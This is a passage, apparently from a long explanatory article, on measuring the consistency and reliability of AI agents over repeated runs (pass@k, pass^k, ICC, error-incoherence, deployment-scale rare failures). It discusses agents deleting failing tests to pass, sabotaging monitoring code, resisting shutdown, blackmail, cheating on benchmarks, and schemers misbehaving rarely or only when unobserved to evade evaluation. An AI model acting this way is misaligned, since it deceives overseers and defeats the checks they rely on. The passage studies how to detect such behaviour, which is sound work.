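The model of independent draws also fails if $p$ changes over time. A provider may update its servers, or traffic may rise during the day, and a rate measured over a month is then an average of several different rates.

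Runs can also share a condition. In the earlier case, an agent always fails on the one machine in 20 that is overloaded. Twenty reruns, each on a randomly chosen machine, all pass 36% of the time, but 20 reruns on a single random machine all pass 95% of the time, because they amount to one rerun. When the shared condition only partly determines the result, statisticians divide the number of runs by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of runs that share a condition and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 20$ and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 20 reruns give about as much information as seven independent ones.

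One run can also influence the next, for example by leaving a file behind or filling a cache that the server uses to answer later requests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. They sent all five requests for a problem in the same batch job, and they acknowledge that caching or changes by the provider would break the assumption of independence. They could not check for drift because they did not know the order in which the provider processed the requests. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work. Spreading the reruns over different machines and days helps prevent the most serious dependence between runs.

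### pass@k and pass^k

The plain success rate goes by the name pass@1. Two related measures describe what happens over several runs: pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a single task with success probability $s$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = s^k$$

Pass@k suits someone who can try several times and recognise a good result, such as a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, while pass^k suits someone who needs the agent to get it right every time.

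Nobody knows $s$, so evaluators estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeeded, the standard estimators are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. The formulas go through every possible group of $k$ runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

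For the coding agent, $m = 20$ and $c = 19$. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and 11,628 of them leave out the run with the deleted test, so pass^5 is 75%. Every group of five contains a success, so pass@5 is 100%. The company could truthfully report either figure, or the single-run success rate of 95%, from the same 20 runs.

Putting the observed success rate into the simple formula gives $0.95^5$, or 77%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average, because it in effect lets the same run count more than once. They also warn that if all runs on a task succeed, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, even though the agent may still sometimes fail. The rule of three is a better guide in that case.

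Estimates of pass^k can be very unstable when a benchmark has few tasks. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests agents three times on each of 119 positions in xiangqi (Chinese chess). Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 22.1%, a pass@3 of 38.7% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. In random subsets of ten positions, its pass^3 was zero about half the time.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues applied these measures to the 60,000 runs described earlier, which cover the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs come from 12 configurations, which combine three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points is the gap between a configuration's best and worst run. For all six pairs of model and harness, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature. With Qwen3-32B in one of the harnesses,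 it was 0.7 points at the usual temperature and 1.2 points at temperature 0.

The model DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one of five runs passes) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (all five pass) of 15.5%. The 37.4-point difference between the last two figures is the average share of tasks on which five runs give a mixture of passes and failures, or about 187 of the 500 tasks.

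The figures also show that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If the agent had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others. For the same reason, applying the formulas to the overall success rate gives wrong answers, so evaluators have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average the results.

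Stronger agents can also solve a task on some runs and fail it on others. Devstral-2, in the other harness, had a pass@1 of 63.5% but solved only 49.1% of tasks in all five runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems such as planning and scheduling, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Claude Code harness. The agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once and 14 in all three runs.

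### What an average score hides

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on their benchmark of 16 programming scenarios. Each scenario is tested with both a relaxed and a rude simulated user, making 32 test points. The model's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94.

Meanwhile, half of the test points changed their result:

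| Formal checks passed | Number of test points |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 runs | 15 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 |

The score moves so little because the changes mostly cancel out. If the 16 unstable points pass or fail independently, the total number of passes typically varies by about two, or six percentage points, from run to run. The formal checks are also only one of six parts of the quality score (language models grade the other five), so a six-point change in them moves the overall score by about one point. An evaluator who saw only the five overall scores would think the agent was very consistent. Podivilov and colleagues use the breakdown to find the scenarios where the agent's behaviour is fragile.

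Some of the fragility may come from task length. In *ARIA*, the car-touchscreen study, scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will fail about 3% of three-step tasks and 18% of 20-step tasks. But *ARIA* repeated only six scenarios, so its result is only suggestive.

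A higher average success rate can also hide declines on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training, on about 500 business tasks in five areas. In banking support, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The observed rate went up on 69 of the 104 banking tasks but down on 28. Some of those declines are surely due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 changes were statistically significant. Still, a bank that uses the agent for one of those 28 tasks would want to test the new version on it before installing it.

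### Separating hard tasks from an inconsistent agent

If an agent has an average score of 73%, the tasks may differ in difficulty, the agent may be inconsistent, or both. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose to separate the two with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, a measure from psychology and medicine:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

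Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks in the agent's success rate, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within tasks, which is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all tasks. The ICC is 1 if every task always passes or always fails, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate.

Two agents could both score 73% while one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other has an ICC of 0.30. For pass/fail results, the between-task and within-task variances add up to 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. The ICC is the between-task share of that total, so the within-task variance is 0.067 for the first agent and 0.138 for the second. Two runs of a task with pass rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance for that task. On average, two runs of the same task therefore disagree 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% of the time for the second.

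The ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent, however, which makes it easy to misread. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent. But their variances imply that two GPT-5 runs on the same question disagreed about 19% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's runs agreed more often because nearly all of them failed. GPT-5's ICC is higher because its success rate varies much more between questions.

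The variance within tasks may not all come from the agent. In this study, runs that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong answers and a language model did the grading, so slow servers and an inconsistent grader could both have contributed. The ICC estimate also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it was 0.428 after two runs per question and 0.304 after 64.

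Milletarì and Kundu organise evaluations in a hierarchy: a scenario, such as retail or banking, contains tasks, and each task has several runs. They then work out how uncertainty passes upwards from one level to the next. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MN}$$

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. The first term remains because a different set of tasks from the same area would have been easier or harder, and repeating the old tasks provides no information about new ones.

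Pooling all runs as if each were a separate task misstates the uncertainty in the failure rate. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points with the correct method and 2.5 with pooling. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For measuring performance on only the original 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because they treated differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

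(The division into variance between and within tasks resembles the division of a model's errors into bias and variance, which researchers have used to study how coherent its mistakes are.)

### When averaging is the right thing to do

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues for averaging out variation when comparing two models, using data from more than 100,000 pairs. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Most of the remaining noise typically comes from variation between a model's answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it.

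HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, has 164 questions. If two models score around 50% and answer each question once, their overall scores have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many answers to each question lowers that threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

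Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict this. They calculate that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so more runs had little variation to average out. They recommend running each problem two or three times and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

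The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues estimate how well one model would do on new problems, and its score depends heavily on which problems the benchmark contains. Wang estimates the difference between two models on the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for most models, and they warn that repeated runs would probably remove more noise at higher settings.

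Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the median standard deviation in their data, 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes nine runs to detect and a one-point improvement takes 36. These methods are well established, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the field mainly needs to use them more consistently.

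Averaging the runs properly lets an evaluator compare agents more precisely, but the average doesn't show which tasks were unstable, whether the failures happened on the same afternoon, or what the agent did when it failed.

A low average may also have a cause other than chance or ability. Kimi K2.6 came last in *AgentLens* with a score of 28.1. Reviews of its trajectories traced most of its failed tool calls to a fault in how an outside provider's software parsed them. More runs would only have estimated the effect of that fault more precisely.

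### Reliability as distinct from capability

Rabanser and colleagues go further and treat reliability as a separate property that evaluators should measure alongside success. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still works when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
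- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how much harm that does.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported that setting.

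In the latest figures on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6%, below the highest accuracy. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents, because when it repeats a task it usually fails every time. A consistent agent can still be useless, so evaluators need to know both its accuracy and its consistency.

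Princeton researchers conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although newer models have since come out. How small the gains look depends partly on the scale. Most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room for the overall score to rise. The gap between agents looks much bigger when measured as distance from a perfect score, with the least reliable agent falling 0.31 short and the most reliable 0.13.

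Results on other tasks also suggest that better models can be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnose the root causes of faults three times each. The share of cases that a method solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share that it solved in some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so Sol's advantage was mostly consistency. Similarly, after the additional training in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the model solved about as many tasks as before in at least one of 20 attempts, but it solved them more regularly.

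The Princeton group corrected its measure of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four runs out of five scored the same as one that passed half the time. The corrected formula, given earlier, gives 0.36 for four passes out of five. This score describes the observed runs, and with only five runs it tends to overstate the agent's long-run consistency. If an agent passes exactly half the time in the long run, its true consistency is 0, but five runs give an average score of 0.2 because chance usually makes the split between passes and failures uneven.

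The team also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies on public websites. An agent that looks up the answers may produce very consistent results without doing the task the benchmark's developers intended.

### Same verdict, different action

All the measures of success described so far compare verdicts, but two runs with the same verdict can still do very different things. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that order tests, medications and referrals in a simulated system of patient records. It ran two small open models on 50 tasks from the MedAgentBench benchmark, five times per task at each of two temperatures (0.05 and 0.7), for 1,000 runs in total. It then compared whether the agent placed an order, what it ordered, and where it sent the order.

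With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order at least once on 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 tasks it changed clinical content between runs, such as the dose, the recorded value or the code for a test. Yet the benchmark's verdict was the same in all five runs on 22 of the 43 tasks.

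Differences between runs that look technical can determine whether an order is created. The agent sometimes sent an order to the correct address on the server and sometimes to a more general one. When the researchers sent an identical order to both, the server created it at the correct address and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders, and it reported success to the agent in either case. Missing orders were also hard to notice. In the tasks where only some runs placed the order, 72 runs didn't, and in 61 of those the agent ended by declaring that it had finished.

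The more runs an evaluator compares, the more likely they are to show some disagreement. A task that fails 5% of the time gives mixed results in about 10% of pairs of runs, 23% of groups of five and 64% of groups of 20. *AgentLens* reports 16 unstable test points, and there would probably have been more with ten runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of runs. For Llama at temperature 0.7, that share was 78%.

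The agents were weak, with average success rates between 18% and 31%, and the researchers don't claim that their rates apply to other agents. In nearly all the tasks where the orders varied but the verdict didn't, the agent failed every run. No agent that passed all five runs of a task changed what it ordered, apart from the wording of a label. So the study shows that an agent with a constant "fail" verdict may be failing in different ways, but it doesn't show any hidden variation behind a constant "pass".

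Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar kinds of actions from run to run but in varying order. Whether the order matters depends on the task. It rarely matters which of two files a coding agent reads first, but a customer-service agent should verify a caller's identity before it issues a refund.

The company's grader restores the original tests and checks that they pass. Of the 19 passing runs, 18 might repair the bug properly while one makes the tests pass by disabling an untested check elsewhere in the project. The success rate would still be 95%, and the company would discover the difference between the runs only by comparing the changes the agent made.

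## What inconsistency does and does not show about an agent's goals

An engineer who sees the agent delete the test in only one run out of 20 may conclude that the deletion must be an accident, reasoning that an agent with a tendency to get rid of inconvenient tests would do so every time.

A company would respond differently to an accident than to a tendency. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, or secretly pursuing an aim the developers did not intend. But the agent may have been confused or made a mistake, and the right fix depends heavily on which of these explanations is true.

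A slip is an action that doesn't serve the agent's goals, such as mistyping a file name and deleting the wrong file. A low-rate tendency is a small but lasting probability of doing something because of what it achieves. For example, an employee who pads one expense claim in fifty does it rarely but on purpose. An agent might do the same, so knowing that it deletes tests only sometimes doesn't tell us whether the deletions are slips or a low-rate tendency.

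### Bias and variance in a model's errors

The most careful attempt to learn about AI goals from inconsistency comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

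Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias. One that is right on average but gives a different weight each time has variance. Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to a model that they retrain many times, whereas Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and repeat the question. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q_i$:

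$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if all its error comes from variation between attempts. It doesn't depend on the total amount of error, so a model can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher error-incoherence.

They measured it on multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), on coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified), and on questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which have all since been overtaken by newer models. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three answers to each of ten prompts with different worked examples, so some of the variance may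 be traceable to the prompt.

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It also rose with the number of actions on coding tasks. Using the developer's settings to let models reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, but this doesn't work for actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

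The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest group, error-incoherence rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose.

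Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. In a blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They make an important exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they expect bias to dominate as models improve. They think their own tasks had no meaningful problem of this kind. The company's deleted test might well fall under the exception, because if developers rewarded the agent during training whenever the tests passed, deleting a failing test may have earned the reward.

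### Why a rare deliberate act scores 0.999

Take two agents that each attempt ten tasks many times and fail 10% of their runs. Agent A always fails the same task and always passes the other nine. Agent B fails every task a tenth of the time. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure error as the squared distance from 1. Added up over the ten tasks, the results are:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
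|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The measure gives the right result here, because a developer can diagnose Agent A's problem by looking at one task, while Agent B's failures could occur on any task.

Now consider a single task that an agent fails with probability $p$. Its average score is $1-p$, which is $p$ short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is $p^2$. The variance of a pass/fail score is $p(1-p)$. Together they add up to $p$, and the share that comes from variance is

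$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

On one pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. The coding agent that deletes the test in 5% of runs scores 0.95. An agent that deliberately sabotages a project once in 1,000 runs scores 0.999, and so does an agent that mistypes a file name once in 1,000 runs, so the score does not distinguish sabotage from a typing error.

This calculation does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the squared-error formula that Hägele and colleagues use for SWE-bench, applied to a task with one test. For multiple-choice questions their main measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squares. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what that measure amounts to when each sample is a single answer. If $m$ is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and $g$ is the share that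 give the correct one, error-incoherence on that question is roughly

$$\frac{1-m}{1-g}$$

If the most common answer is correct, $m$ and $g$ are equal and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model is wrong. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the original code on invented answers. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. So the logarithmic measure is no better at identifying a rare deliberate act.

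The score also depends on which runs the evaluator treats as repetitions of the same task. If one run out of 20 is on an overloaded machine, and the agent deletes the test only in that run, its error-incoherence is 0.95 over all runs but 0 over the runs on overloaded machines, where it always deletes the test. The same calculation applies to an agent that sabotages a project whenever it finds signs that nobody is monitoring it.

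Even behaviour that is random under every condition can serve a purpose. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

### The dispute over the paper

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper gives "incoherent" a technical meaning and then draws conclusions that depend on the everyday meaning. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, even though it nearly always achieves its aim. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as very coherent.

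Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model but thought the high-variance model would still be good news. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, which would make it harder for many copies to carry out a long plan together. This inconsistency offers less protection against harm that takes only one run, such as deleting a database.

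The post also argues that the original announcement overstated the effect of size, since in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. With Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a clear rise. One of those two was the artificial optimiser. The other was a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 AI models, people, organisms and institutions by either intelligence or coherence, and the ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Only the third setting measured the errors of a working language model, and its result was mixed.

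The authors conceded part of the criticism. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post, and in another reply the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still maintained the narrower claim that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more coherent.

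Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the measure itself could produce the rise in error-incoherence with model size. For example, a small model might always get 40 of 100 questions wrong and get each of the other 60 wrong 10% of the time. It makes 46 errors on average, of which 6 are lapses on questions it usually gets right, so its error-incoherence is about 0.13. A larger model might always get 5 wrong and get each of the other 95 wrong 5% of the time. It makes 9.75 errors on average, of which 4.75 are lapses, so its error-incoherence is about 0.49. The larger model lapses half as often on the questions it can do, but its error-incoherence is almost four times as high because it makes far fewer consistent errors.

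They then tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This shows that the larger models were more consistent overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater intelligence makes a model less coherent. Variance could still make up a larger share of the errors that remain, as claimed.

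This criticism doesn't obviously apply to the result on length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so an effect that raises error-incoherence as accuracy improves would tend to weaken the rise in error-incoherence with length.

The main doubt about whether longer reasoning causes inconsistency is that a question's difficulty could cause both. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Some critics were unconvinced, because a short argument may be able to justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long argument can justify several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out, so the cause of the well-established link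 between length and inconsistency is still uncertain.

The disagreement most relevant to a single failed run is about models that hide their aims. According to the LessWrong post, the paper more or less assumes that such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive schemer would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would show up as bias. That is true if the schemer acts on its hidden aims in most of the measured runs. But a schemer has strong reason to behave well during tests, and if it acted on those aims in one test run out of 1,000, it would score 0.999 on the paper's measure. The revised blog post acknowledges that the method needs well-defined targets, such as correct answers or unit tests, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

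### What widespread inconsistency does show

Constant self-contradiction is good evidence against a model having a stable goal. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to a range of models, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. To avoid contradictions caused by ambiguity (the question has several reasonable readings) or indifference (the model has no preference but must choose something), they used short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and let the models answer in their own words.

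Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Some models that researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour to study misalignment were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of its identity when asked 20 times to describe itself. If one answer from such a model expresses a wish for power, that does not show that the model as a whole wants power.

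The company's agent, by contrast, behaved the same way in 19 of 20 runs. Its one deletion could be an occasional slip by an agent with a stable aim of fixing bugs. It could also come from a stable aim of making the tests pass, which usually leads to a proper repair and occasionally to a deletion. Twenty consistent answers do not rule out a rare tendency, just as 20 clean reruns do not rule out a rare failure.

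### Telling a slip from a low-rate tendency

The company can't decide between these explanations from the rate alone. It can start by reading the agent's final report and what the agent wrote and did before the deletion. If the agent noted that the bug was difficult, looked for a way to get a passing result, deleted the test and left the deletion out of its report, each step fits an effort to look successful. If it wrote that the test checked a feature the project had dropped, and its report mentioned the deletion, it was probably mistaken.

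An action that looks purposeful can come from confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. Graham and colleagues attribute the earlier variation between runs to models resolving an ambiguous prompt in different ways. For this reason, *Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of how to establish whether a model's behaviour reflects malign intent, begins an investigation by generating several hypotheses about the cause.

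The written reasoning may also fail to reveal the real cause, so a confession in it is stronger evidence than the lack of one. In another experiment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often a model resorted to blackmail, so something else must have caused the blackmail. OpenAI found that after some training, its model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was being tested. And if developers reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this kind of training on the CoT (chain of thought, or written reasoning) has happened by mistake.

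With several failures, the company can check whether they all favor the same outcome. Suppose one of the project's 40 tests is failing, and the agent deletes only that test in each of five runs. If it picked tests at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 40⁵, or about 1 in 100 million. That would rule out typing errors, but the agent might still be repeatedly mistaking the failing test for an outdated one. The company should therefore also check whether the agent deletes outdated tests that pass, as it would if it wanted to tidy up.

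Anthropic investigated several security incidents involving its Claude models and found that the errors leaned the same way. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. But investigators who look only at incidents will mainly see errors that led to harm. If a model had sometimes mistaken a simulation for the real internet and stopped work, nobody would have investigated. To show that errors lean one way, investigators would also have to examine runs that ended harmlessly.

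The company can also change what the agent gains by deleting tests. Accidental deletions should become more common when the task is longer or more confusing, and purposeful ones when deleting tests helps the agent pass. The company could tell the agent in half the runs that the grader will restore any deleted tests, and keep everything else the same. If deletions nearly stop in those runs, the agent was probably deleting tests to get a pass. A clearer instruction such as "never delete tests" would be weaker evidence of this, because it could also work by correcting a misunderstanding. The fall in cheating under *ImpossibleBench*'s strictest prompt is ambiguous in the same way, because that prompt told the model what to do with a flawed test.

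Other changes can test for particular kinds of confusion. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the risky decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction during a long run. If the failure persists, the evaluator explicitly lets the agent ask for more information, in case it never found out about the danger. The post attributes any remaining failures to wrong values and predicts there will be few. These steps are useful in this order, but the prediction is untested, and a reminder could also make a scheming agent more careful by suggesting that someone is watching.

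Even when chance starts a failure, the agent may still be pursuing a goal. A comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which runs split into two groups according to how the model's reasoning began, before it had taken any action. One group went on to cheat about 80% of the time and the other almost never. The commenter concludes that the model was not deciding to cheat, since chance in the opening paragraphs determined what it went on to do. But chance may determine how a model's reasoning begins while everything after that is directed at cheating. If the groups were equally large, the error-incoherence would be about 0.6 across all runs, with an overall cheating rate of about 40%, but only 0.2 within the group that usually cheated.

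Comparing rates takes many more runs when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deletions from 5% to 1%, the company would need about 280 runs with each version of the instructions. For a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 with each. The company may need fewer runs if it restarts the bad run shortly before the deletion. If the agent deletes the test in 40% of those continuations, about 80 restarts with each version are enough to detect a fall to 20%.

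## The argument that rare failures matter at deployment scale

Suppose the company rewrites its agent's instructions, and the agent now deletes the failing test in only one run out of 100,000. If the company checks the new version with 3,000 runs, it has a 97% chance of seeing no deletions ($0.99999^{3000} = 0.970$). If customers then run the agent ten million times, about 100 of those runs will end with a missing test and a report that all is well.

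According to the scale argument, a failure can be too rare to recur in testing, or even to appear there, and still matter once a system is in heavy use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about events that nobody observed during development. The argument has four premises:

- The failure has a nonzero probability in each run.
- People will run the system very many times.
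- The failure is at least as common in real use as in testing.
- Some failures are impossible to undo, and successes elsewhere don't make up for them.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the gap between testing and use. If a rare kind of case makes up a fraction $\epsilon$ of all runs, the probability that it stays out of $m$ test runs and then turns up at least once in $N$ runs of real use is

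$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right] \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

If a company runs an agent 3,000 times in testing and ten million times in deployment, any failure with a rate between about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 3 million has at least a 95% chance of being absent from the tests and then appearing in deployment. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure in testing, the company would need about 300,000 test runs.

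### "Anything happens if you run it often enough"

A sceptic may object that this argument would justify investigating almost every conceivable disaster, which nobody can do. A model that samples its tokens gives some probability to almost any text, so almost every such disaster has a nonzero rate.

The objection is right that a nonzero probability means little by itself. If a destructive command is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one in a million, the agent will write the command about once in $10^{120}$ attempts, so it will almost certainly not appear in ten million runs. The argument works only if the failure rate is not far below one divided by the number of runs, so anyone making it has to estimate the rate.

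Even one observed failure can be used to estimate the failure rate. If the company sees one deletion in 3,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Over ten million runs, that means between about 80 and 19,000 deletions. The failure may not recur in the next hundred reruns, but the company now knows that it can happen.

If the company watches for many kinds of failure at once, a failure it sees in testing may be much rarer than it looks. With 100 kinds, each at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them in 3,000 runs. A kind seen once in those runs will look more than 30 times as common as it is. Even so, each of the 100 kinds, including those not seen in testing, would occur about 100 times in ten million runs.

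### Forecasting failures that testing did not produce

An evaluator needs more than a pass or fail from each test to estimate a failure rate too low to show up in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. One query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and another once in a billion, but an evaluator who samples a single response to each will almost certainly see two safe answers.

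The method uses the worst queries in a small evaluation to predict how bad the worst ones will be in a large deployment:

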